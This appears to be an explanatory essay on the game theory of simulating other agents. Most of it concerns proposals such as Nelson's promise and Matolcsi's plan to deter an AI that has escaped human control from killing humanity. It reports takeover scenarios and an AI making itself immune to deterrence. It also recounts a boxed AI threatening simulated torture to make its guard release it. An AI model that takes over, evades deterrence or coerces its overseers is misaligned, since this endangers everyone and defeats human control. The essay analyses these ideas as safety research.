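Alice can do better if she has a safer option. Suppose she can trust the robot partially, so that she and Bob each earn $10,000 if it cooperates and she loses $25,000 if it steals. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she will prefer partial trust, which earns Bob much less. Bob therefore has a reason not to lower the rate below 88%, and at that rate full trust earns Alice almost $6,000 on average. In one equilibrium, Bob usually sends this robot and occasionally sends one that always steals, and both players still profit.

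### When being predictable is a weakness

The simulated player gains in the trust game because Alice wants to do business with a partner who cooperates. When the players' interests are opposed, a player who can be simulated only becomes easier to beat. Suppose two people each pick a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, the second pays the first $1, and otherwise the first pays the second $1. If the first picks at random, she loses an average of 80 cents a round. If she could freely simulate the second's choice, she would win $1 every time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the ability to simulate never hurts the player who has it and never helps the player who can be simulated. This is why trading firms don't show competitors their code.

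Simulation can even hurt both players. Suppose someone proposes a joint business that will earn each partner 100. The other partner will keep their share in an account protected by a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and the proposer will go to prison if she guesses wrong, so accepting is normally safe. But if she can easily simulate the partner choosing a password, she can steal the money. The partner foresees this and declines, so neither earns the 100. As Kovařík and colleagues point out, if the simulation reveals only the probability of each password, the partner can pick one at random and keep it secret.

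More surprisingly, being able to simulate someone can hurt the simulating player alone, even if it is free and she doesn't have to do it. In this game, her payoff comes first:

| | The other picks left | The other picks right |
|---|---|---|
| She picks up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| She picks down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Whichever move she picks, left is better for the other player, so without simulation she expects left, picks down and gets 2. But if the other player expects her to simulate them first, they can pick right, knowing she will respond by picking up. The other player then gets 2 instead of 1, and she gets 1 instead of 2. A player can therefore use a visible commitment to exploit whoever sees it, and this can lead players to race to commit first.

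A civilisation that opens itself to inspection can't know which of these games it is playing. It hopes that its simulators resemble Alice, who pays to find out whether she can trust someone. But they could be looking for people they can safely exploit, and a civilisation that had proved it would be generous whatever happened would be easy to exploit.

### What a civilisation would need to know

A player who submits a program can design it with the other player's response in mind, because no one has simulated it yet. If our simulators have already run a copy of us and made their decision, we are in the position of the program, not the programmer. Choosing generously is then like taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and a causal decision theorist will again reply that it is too late to affect the simulators' decision. Oesterheld told Filan that he doesn't think anyone has fully settled how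 the programmer's point of view relates to the program's.

Even if we could act first, matching would be reliable only if the other player had access to our real decision procedure. Alice has to worry that Bobble might give her fake code, or change the code after she has tested it. A civilisation could try to make its intentions easy to read, for example by writing the simulation policy into a constitution. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell have suggested that institutions are already partly transparent because outsiders can inspect their laws and constitutions. But we have no evidence that anyone outside our world would read our constitution, or that they could read anything else about us.

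The simulation also has to be accurate. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament for programs that could read each other, in which many entries only searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thought the winner contained the right words and defected anyway. A resolution to build afterlives in five hundred years is a little like those words, since we could make it and then not keep it. To find out whether we would keep it, simulators might have to run our history until we had the necessary computers. We couldn't tell whether they had done so or had relied on a rough model that got us wrong.

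If they did run our whole history as a test, we might be the people in the test. In Oesterheld's program, a simulated run produces a move and then ends, and only the real players receive any money. This doesn't matter when the simulated player is a few lines of code. But if simulated people are conscious, as the simulation policy assumes, a civilisation could make the generous choice in a test run, and its simulators could then switch the test off and reward another copy.

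Finally, the other player's response has to depend on what the simulation reveals. Alice's does, because she would lose $100,000 by trusting an AI that defects. Kovařík and colleagues assume throughout that the simulating player gives the reply that is best for her. But our simulators get nothing back for rewarding us, so if they were selfish, they would do best to give us nothing, whatever the simulation revealed.

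So we would have to hope that they had committed to a conditional policy, such as Oesterheld's program, or that they liked rewarding generosity for its own sake. A player in a program game can check this by reading the other program, but we don't have their code. In later research that Oesterheld described to Filan, players see only a signal of how similar their programs are, which can also support cooperation, but we don't have that signal either.

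Without them, even someone who moves first has to guess. In the game with $1 and $3, suppose you can't read the other program, which is either Oesterheld's, with ε at 1%, or one that ignores what yours does. Cooperating costs you $1 in either case, and raises your chance of receiving $3 by 99 percentage points if the program is Oesterheld's. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if you are more than about 34% sure that it is. At the earlier stakes of 1 against 100, the threshold for building afterlives is only about 1%, but a civilisation cannot find out whether the true probability is higher or lower than that.

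## Simulated worlds as an offer to a hostile AI

A civilisation that hopes for kind simulators can't inspect them or bargain with them. Some people have proposed reversing the roles, so that humans run the simulations and an AI that has escaped human control can't be sure whether it is in one. Humanity would commit to simulating such AIs and rewarding them if they spare the people around them. A real AI about to kill everybody would then have to consider that it might be in one of the simulations.

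### Nelson's promise

Rolf Nelson suggested this on a mailing list in 2007. He imagined two futures. In one, somebody builds a friendly AI in 2040 and all is well. In the other, somebody accidentally releases a rogue AI whose only goal is to complete a certain calculation to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the whole Earth into computer hardware, which would kill everyone. Nelson asked what a person in 2007 could do to deter the rogue AI, assuming nobody could make the first future more likely.

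He answered with a public promise. If the friendly AI arrives, then in about 2050 he will ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals, beliefs and observations. The copy will think that it is 2040 and that it is deciding whether to destroy mankind. If it goes ahead, he will switch it off before it finishes its calculation. If it makes itself friendly and calculates harmlessly, he will let it finish. A real rogue AI that had read the whole internet would know about this promise, and couldn't tell whether it was the original or the copy.

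Nelson added a second promise in case the first had the wrong terms. In 2050 he would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best in 2007, and then act as if he had made that one.

In his blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson noted that his plan resembled Elga's story of Dr. Evil, and guessed that Elga would not really surrender. He thought the plan had a small chance of working but might be worth trying with so much at stake. It could fail, for example, if the AI destroyed the world before thinking about simulations, if its makers programmed it to be certain that its world was real, or if it cared only about things outside any simulation.

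The original promise has a serious problem if the AI cares only about what happens outside simulations. An AI that wants only the answer to a calculation can get it inside a simulation, because the answer is the same everywhere. But an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible may not count simulated ones. It would then conclude that nothing it did in a simulation could matter, so it should act as if its world were real.

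People who discussed the idea on LessWrong in 2010 recast it as acausal trade between AIs that win in different possible worlds. The friendly AI rewards the rogue AI in the world where humans have won, and in return the rogue AI spares the humans in the world where it has won. The rogue AI doesn't have to wonder whether it is in a simulation, as long as it cares about what happens in other worlds.

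Nick Bostrom calls this use of an AI's doubts "anthropic capture". The blogger Scott Alexander calls a similar trick "simulation capture", but in his example the AI uses the trick on a human. An AI locked in a box tells its guard that it is simulating many copies of him and will torture every copy that refuses to let it out.

### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, worked out the exchange in much more detail. His plan has four steps:

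1. In some worlds, humanity builds a superintelligent AI that shares its aims, and goes on to control a large part of the universe.
2. These winners spend a small fraction of their resources on simulating many societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations have to fool a young AI that is only just clever enough to take over its world. If no computer simulation is good enough, the winners can use real planets under a sky of fake stars.
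3. When an AI takes over one of these worlds, the winners watch what it does. To pass, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave the humans unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real.
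4. If it passes, the winners give it ten planets in the real universe, to use as it likes short of torturing anyone. If it fails, the most it can expect is a computer to go on running on.

Now suppose that humans lose and a real AI takes over. It has read about the plan and can't rule out being in one of the simulations, so it rewrites its code to make itself unwilling to harm the people on Earth. Then it sets off to conquer the rest of the universe. As its empire grows, it becomes surer that its world is real, because nobody would bother to simulate so much, but it is still unwilling to harm the people on Earth because of the change it made.

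Matolcsi admits that, despite his title, the plan contains no clever trick. People in lucky worlds give up resources to save people in unlucky ones. He would reduce the offer in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over, but would still give it two planets if it left only a small population alive. He would add up to ten more if the AI improved Earth in ways its inhabitants didn't mind.

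The plan also raises the moral problem that troubled the builders of afterlives, because it would put people through an AI takeover as a test. Matolcsi would prefer to fill the simulations with mindless figures, or with actors from outside. If that let the AI tell it was in a simulation, he would give everyone inside an afterlife good enough to make them glad to have existed. His plan would then include something like the original simulation policy, though its purpose would be to save people at the base level.

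### What the offer has to be worth

Let *s* be the AI's credence that it is in one of these simulations. Suppose that it values all planets equally and expects nothing if it refuses while simulated. Its gains in planets, leaving out the rest of the universe, which it can have either way, are:

| | It is in a simulation | Its world is real |
|---|---|---|
| It spares Earth | 10 | 0 |
| It takes Earth | 0 | 1 |

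Sparing Earth is better if

10*s* > 1 − *s*

which means that *s* must be more than 1/11, or about 9%. Even causal decision theory recommends accepting at that point, as it can with other simulators who watch and reward.

How high *s* is depends on how often humans win and how many simulations they run. Suppose that humans win in a share *w* of the worlds where they build powerful AI, that each winning civilisation runs *N* simulations, and that an AI takes over all the others. If the AI divides its credence equally among all the AIs in its position, as in the button game, then

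*s* = *wN* / (*wN* + 1 − *w*)

If humans win one time in ten, one simulation makes *s* 10%, which is just enough. If they win one time in a hundred, they need ten simulations and have to give away 100 planets in all. If they win one time in a million, they need 100,000 simulations and have to give away a million planets. So the number of planets they give away is roughly one divided by their chance of winning.

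Matolcsi at first stressed the number of simulations, but several commenters argued that only the total number of planets offered matters. For an AI that counts planets, one simulation with a prize of a million planets has the same expected value as 100,000 simulations with a prize of ten each. A single large prize also avoids the dispute between halfers and thirders. If only one world exists, and humans either win in it or don't, a halfer AI would be no more confident of being in a simulation if the winners would run 100,000 simulations rather than one, but it would still respond to a bigger prize.

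Matolcsi agreed that the number of simulations shouldn't matter to an ideal reasoner. He would still run many, because the first AI to take over may not reason ideally. It might simply notice that most AIs in its position are simulated and decide to be careful.

A larger problem is that the AI may lose much more than one planet by sparing Earth. It might be able to start colonising space soonest by turning the whole Earth into a factory, and having to protect the inhabitants would delay it. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach. A galaxy like ours has around a hundred billion stars, so an AI that valued every planet equally would not give up three galaxies for a reward of ten planets unless it was almost completely certain of being in a simulation.

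The winners would therefore have to offer more. Three galaxies are only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, and Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in a hundred million, even if it were racing against expanding alien civilisations. If humans win one time in ten, the winners would have to give up about nine parts in a hundred million to cover that higher loss, which a few enthusiasts might be able to provide between them. But if humans win only one time in a hundred million, the winners would have to hand over practically everything.

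### How rare is success?

Nate Soares, who had argued in a 2022 essay that decision theory won't save us from a hostile AI, thought that the offer could require humans to give up far too much. His objection starts from the many-worlds view of physics, on which the branches where humans win exist alongside those where they lose. Soares argued that giving humanity a 20% chance of survival doesn't imply that humans survive in 20% of the branches that start from today. If you know that a coin is either double-headed or double-tailed, you should give heads a probability of one half, but it won't land heads in half of the branches. Similarly, we may be unsure whether humanity can build AI safely, even though the answer is nearly the same in every branch.

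Suppose we are on course to lose, and 75 even-odds quantum coincidences would all have to go our way to save us. Then the winning share is 1 in 2⁷⁵, or about one in 38 sextillion. Soares calculated that the winners could give away all the matter they controlled and still struggle to obtain a single star for the losers.

Matolcsi answered that the winners could come from a human history that diverged from ours 200 years ago, not just from branches that split off today, as long as the people in it were similar enough to make the same sort of plan. Soares agreed that going back further makes success less rare, but said that people whose history diverged from ours long ago have a huge number of other doomed populations to consider, and no particular reason to spend their planets on us. The people most like us have the most reason to save us, but nearly all of them are dead as well.

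Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, also argued that Soares couldn't consistently work on AI safety while believing that success was so rare. Chance events at the quantum level affect which children are born and who falls ill. Suppose Soares's whole career lowered the risk of an AI takeover by only one in ten billion. Then a single chance event decades ago, by determining whether he was born, changed humanity's prospects by trillions of times more than 1 in 2⁷⁵. If his career lowered the risk by less than one in ten billion, he would do more good by buying mosquito nets.

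This is a good argument against the most extreme figure. Soares replied that 2⁷⁵ was the point at which the survivors would have too little to trade for a star, not an estimate for people living today, and that 75 coincidences starting 50 years ago could very likely have saved us. But the argument doesn't show that success is common enough. Matolcsi conceded that if success were as rare as one in a billion, it would be hard to offer an AI enough for a year's delay.

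### Whose AI are the winners paying?

Soares's second objection was that the winners wouldn't know which AIs to reward. The AI wants paperclips in one branch and giant gold obelisks in another, and the winners would have trouble working out exactly what killed everybody else. They could imagine any number of plausible AIs that no branch contains. If they spread the reward over every AI they could imagine, hardly anything would reach the ones that actually exist.

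Matolcsi thought that this mattered much less if the winners ran simulations. He gave the example of a universe with only two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. Aliens are simulating one of them, and the other is real. God tells both AIs that if they give up a planet, the simulated one will receive ten in return and the real one will receive nothing. Neither can tell which it is, so both give one up. The real AI does so even though the aliens have never thought of it and have simulated an AI with different goals.

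So the simulated AI doesn't have to be a copy of the real one. The winners only have to choose their simulated AIs so that a real one can't tell it isn't one of them. Soares doubted that they could, because a real AI might notice that its world fitted the laws of physics and the history of the universe better than a typical invented world would, and conclude that it was almost certainly real.

The two men started to draft a bet on this for a panel of judges, but Soares conceded the point before they had agreed on the terms. He accepted that the winners could, for example, watch for alien species in their own part of the universe that were about to release a dangerous AI, and make the offer to those AIs. Every AI they rewarded would then be of a kind that really occurs.

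But other simulators may make competing offers. Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that an AI that had won could run simulations of its own youth and reward the copies that took everything. If humans had little chance of winning, the AI would have far more resources for this than they would. Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes fewer resources than any other part of the plan, and that the AI would have to offer larger rewards than humanity. Some humans would give ten planets to save one Earth, but an AI that values all planets equally would never give ten to gain one.

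### An AI that refuses to listen

A commenter in the 2010 discussion suggested that a rogue AI could protect itself from Nelson's promise if, before looking at the outside world, it made itself unable to understand such threats. When Nelson simulated the AI, he would find that it had already done this and that his threat was useless.

Another commenter worked out when this would be sensible. Let *b* be the AI's chance of finishing its calculation if it takes the Earth, *g* its chance if it spares the Earth, and *n* its credence that it is not in a simulation. If it makes itself deaf to the promise, it succeeds only if its world is real, so its chance is *b* × *n*. If it goes along with the promise, its chance is *g* either way. It should therefore make itself deaf only if

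*b* × *n* > *g*

If an AI has a 99% chance of success by taking the Earth and a 95% chance by sparing it, taking the Earth is the better choice only when *n* is above about 96%. An AI that sees at least a 5% chance that it is in a simulation therefore does better by sparing the Earth. The commenter concluded that nobody should build an AI that rejects the simulation argument.

This calculation assumes that the simulators will carry out their plan whatever the AI does. If they would abandon it on finding that the AI couldn't hear them, the AI would have a much better reason to stop listening. But the simulators can foresee this and resolve to punish deaf AIs anyway, and a clever AI would foresee that and keep listening. Each side wants to be the first to commit irrevocably, and the way to do that is to commit before thinking about what the other might do. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo called this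 the commitment races problem. If both sides commit in haste, the AI destroys the Earth and the simulators punish it even though the threat didn't deter it.

Matolcsi tries to stay out of the race by making an offer instead of a threat. Even an AI that refuses gets a computer to run on, and he wants every AI he creates to end up satisfied that it exists. An AI may deter threats by ignoring them, but if it ignores an offer of ten planets, it just doesn't get them. Soares was not fully persuaded, because some AIs might care mostly about what all their copies experience. Such an AI could be better off if nobody had simulated it, and he thinks it would treat the offer as a kind of threat and ignore it.

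An offer doesn't end the race either. The AI could commit to sparing Earth only in exchange for a thousand planets, and the winners could commit to giving no more than two. Buck Shlegeris, who also works on AI safety, advised Matolcsi not to promise anything so definite. He thought people should commit only to considering the argument carefully once they have powerful AI to help them, because acausal trade is "potentially really scary".

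For similar reasons, a commenter on the forum post *worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that acausal trade between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but expects the danger of extortion to grow once a civilisation has its own advanced AI. Matolcsi's plan depends on such a civilisation to do the trading, and people today can only announce what they hope their successors will do.

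### Paying after the danger has passed

Suppose humans have won and run their simulation, and the AI in it has spared its simulated humans and is waiting for its ten planets. The winners seem to have no reason to hand the planets over. They are already safe, and the AIs they hoped to influence will never find out whether they honored the offer, because those AIs are in other branches or too far away for any signal to reach them.

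Suppose that there is one simulated AI for every real one, and that both sides care about what happens everywhere. Humans value a saved Earth at 100 and the ten planets at 1, and the AI values each planet at 1. If we leave out the small cost of running the simulation, the gains for humans and then for the AI are:

| | The AI spares Earth | The AI takes Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Humans reward AIs that spare Earth | 99, 9 | 0, 0 |
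| Humans never pay | 100, −1 | 0, 0 |

Refusing to reward the AI never leaves the humans worse off, and it leaves them better off if the AI spares Earth. If the AI expects them to reason like this, it takes Earth, and both sides get 0 when they could have had 99 and 9. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but only for the humans, who know whether they are in the simulation. The AI doesn't know, so if it expects the humans to reward it, it has a reason to spare Earth because doing so may earn the reward.

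The winners are in the same position as Bobble, the company that might have told its AI to steal Alice's money. Alice could at least pay a programmer to test Bobble's AI before she trusted it. A young AI on Earth would have to trust people who don't exist yet, or who live in another branch. It can only predict whether they would hand over the planets they promised, and the offer works only if its prediction depends on what they would really do. If the AI would expect the planets even from people who were going to break their word, or would never expect them from anyone, the winners gain nothing by handing them over.

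One commenter thought that the AI, having no idea whether the winners would honor the deal, would put the chance at 50% and accept. It might, since a 50% chance of getting ten planets is worth giving up one. But the winners would then have no reason to honor the deal, because the AI's guess would be the same whatever they did.

Greenblatt saw a related difficulty in the timing. The AI has to make its greatest sacrifices during and just after the takeover, when it may not yet be good at predicting a distant civilisation. The winners would know this and realise that the AI's early decisions hadn't depended on theirs.

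A well-known puzzle about a man stranded in the desert has the same structure. A driver who is good at reading people will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her from a cash machine when they arrive. Once he is in town, he would rather keep his money, and if she can see this, she leaves him in the desert. The winners are under even less pressure to keep their commitment than he is, because he at least owes the driver his life and nobody rescued them.

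What the winners should do depends on their decision theory and on what they care about:

- Under causal decision theory, they should not pay, because payment can't save anyone.
- Under evidential decision theory, they should pay if they care enough about people in other branches, since their paying is evidence that AIs elsewhere predicted payment and spared those people. If they care only about their own world, they should keep the planets.
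- Under a policy-level theory, even people who care only about their own world should pay, because they would have wanted this rule before they knew whether they would win.

Greenblatt concluded that committing in advance helps only in a narrow set of cases, mainly for followers of evidential decision theory who care much more about their own world than about others. Everyone else will either follow through without a commitment or see no point in making one.

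### "Yelling at my future self"

Matolcsi expects to be tempted to break the commitment himself. He now fears that an AI will kill everyone he knows, and a few planets seem very little to give up to prevent that. But if all goes well, in a million years he and his friends will be safe, and he may have become a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible and doesn't mind where it is. Giving up ten planets to save one will then look like a bad trade. He described his commitment as "just my current self yelling at my future self" to give up the planets anyway.

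Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, didn't see why the future self would honor the commitment. A child might solemnly promise to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever became rich, then ignore the promise as an adult. Matolcsi replied that if the child had promised only a hundred-millionth of his fortune, the adult would usually keep his word. Dai answered that rich people today care little about such a small fraction because they run out of good ways to spend money, while a utilitarian who could always turn more planets into more happy lives would care about every planet.

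Matolcsi promised less than he had first intended. He said that if humanity wins and he is there to see it, he will remember how frightening it was not to know the outcome. Unless someone has discovered a good reason against the plan, he will then argue for it and, if necessary, spend a significant part of his own resources on it. His promise still gives some evidence to an AI that reads it, and providing such evidence was his main reason for writing the post. But he made the promise while still afraid, and the AI has to predict how people will act once they no longer are.

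Soares raised the same worry as his third objection. He guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones, since people have more fun together than in separate rooms, so the winners would have better uses for their planets. Matolcsi replied that a small minority who cared about the losers could provide all the resources, and that a future in which nobody was free to do so wouldn't be much of a victory. He added that people who warn parents that AI will kill their children shouldn't then refuse to give up a billionth of the universe to save them.

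They also disagreed about whether our own decision to reward the AI would help save us. Matolcsi thought it would, because our willingness is evidence that luckier civilisations are willing too. Soares compared us to a child who watches a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. The child may think somewhat like the fireman, but he deserves almost none of the credit for the rescue.

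Matolcsi and Greenblatt preferred to think of the plan as insurance. If every young civilisation is either almost certain to survive AI or almost certain not to, and none yet knows which, they would all gain by agreeing that the survivors will rescue the rest. Soares doubted that the terms would be good for us. Civilisations that expect to do well have little reason to share insurance with one that is handling AI badly, much as people don't want to share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker. Like the simulation policy, the insurance works only if the survivors keep the agreement after learning that they never needed it.

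### Where the dispute stands

In 2024 Soares conceded that an AI might keep humans, or records of them, because somebody else would pay for them. But he thinks hidden simulations are an unnecessary complication. Rich aliens who met the AI could tell it who they were and buy its humans for a star or two, and an AI that foresaw this would keep humans or their records to sell. He calls this "sale to local aliens" and expects the results to be strange rather than pleasant, since the buyers might want us for their own purposes. Matolcsi would still run simulations, to protect people in worlds where the AI finds no friendly aliens within reach.

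In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that if a hostile AI took over, about half of all people would die, with a 25% chance that nobody would survive. He thought that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and gave a roughly 70% chance that, once in control, it would have enough motive to keep them alive. Some of that motive could be slight kindness, but he attributed rather more of it to trade, including anthropic capture. In later comments he put the chance that trade would provide enough incentive at about 75%, if the AI cared about such trades and nobody offered it more for something else.

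That second condition is a weak point. One commenter argued that some buyers might prefer humans frozen in their original state, or would be content with digital copies, which the AI could store at almost no expense and sell to anyone. He thought trade was less than 50% likely to save us from something like death, and would have said less than 1% if he hadn't doubted his own reasoning. Soares also thought Greenblatt's outcome was too specific to deserve such a high probability. He was happy to acknowledge the possibility, but didn't think people had to mention it whenever they warned that AI could kill everyone.

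A simpler plan is to train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this until it can never be sure that it has reached the real world. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this plan in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think it is unlikely to help, partly because AIs can already often tell when someone is testing them. *The Reverse Basilisk*, a forum discussion of Nelson's idea, contains the similar objection that anyone who needed such a test would be barely capable of building a superintelligent AI, and so couldn't keep a fake world consistent enough to fool it.

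These objections are strong against simulations that people might build now, but Matolcsi had already accepted that those would fail. His simulators would have a large part of the universe and superintelligent AIs to help them, and they would only have to fool an AI that had just taken over one planet. The AI's main reason to doubt his offer would be that people who no longer need its mercy might not reward it.

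Some supporters address the AI directly. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* tells its AI reader that it is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence, with an unknown number of levels above it, and cites Nelson's plan as one of the reasons. Forum posts from February 2026 still link to Matolcsi's proposal. They discuss whether AIs that seek rewards would respond to distant incentives and how treating AIs well might make them less inclined to take over. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, sees little reason in any of this to change what people do today. In his view, the winners can only share what they have won, so making it more likely that humans keep control of AI is the best way to help both ourselves and people in unlucky worlds.
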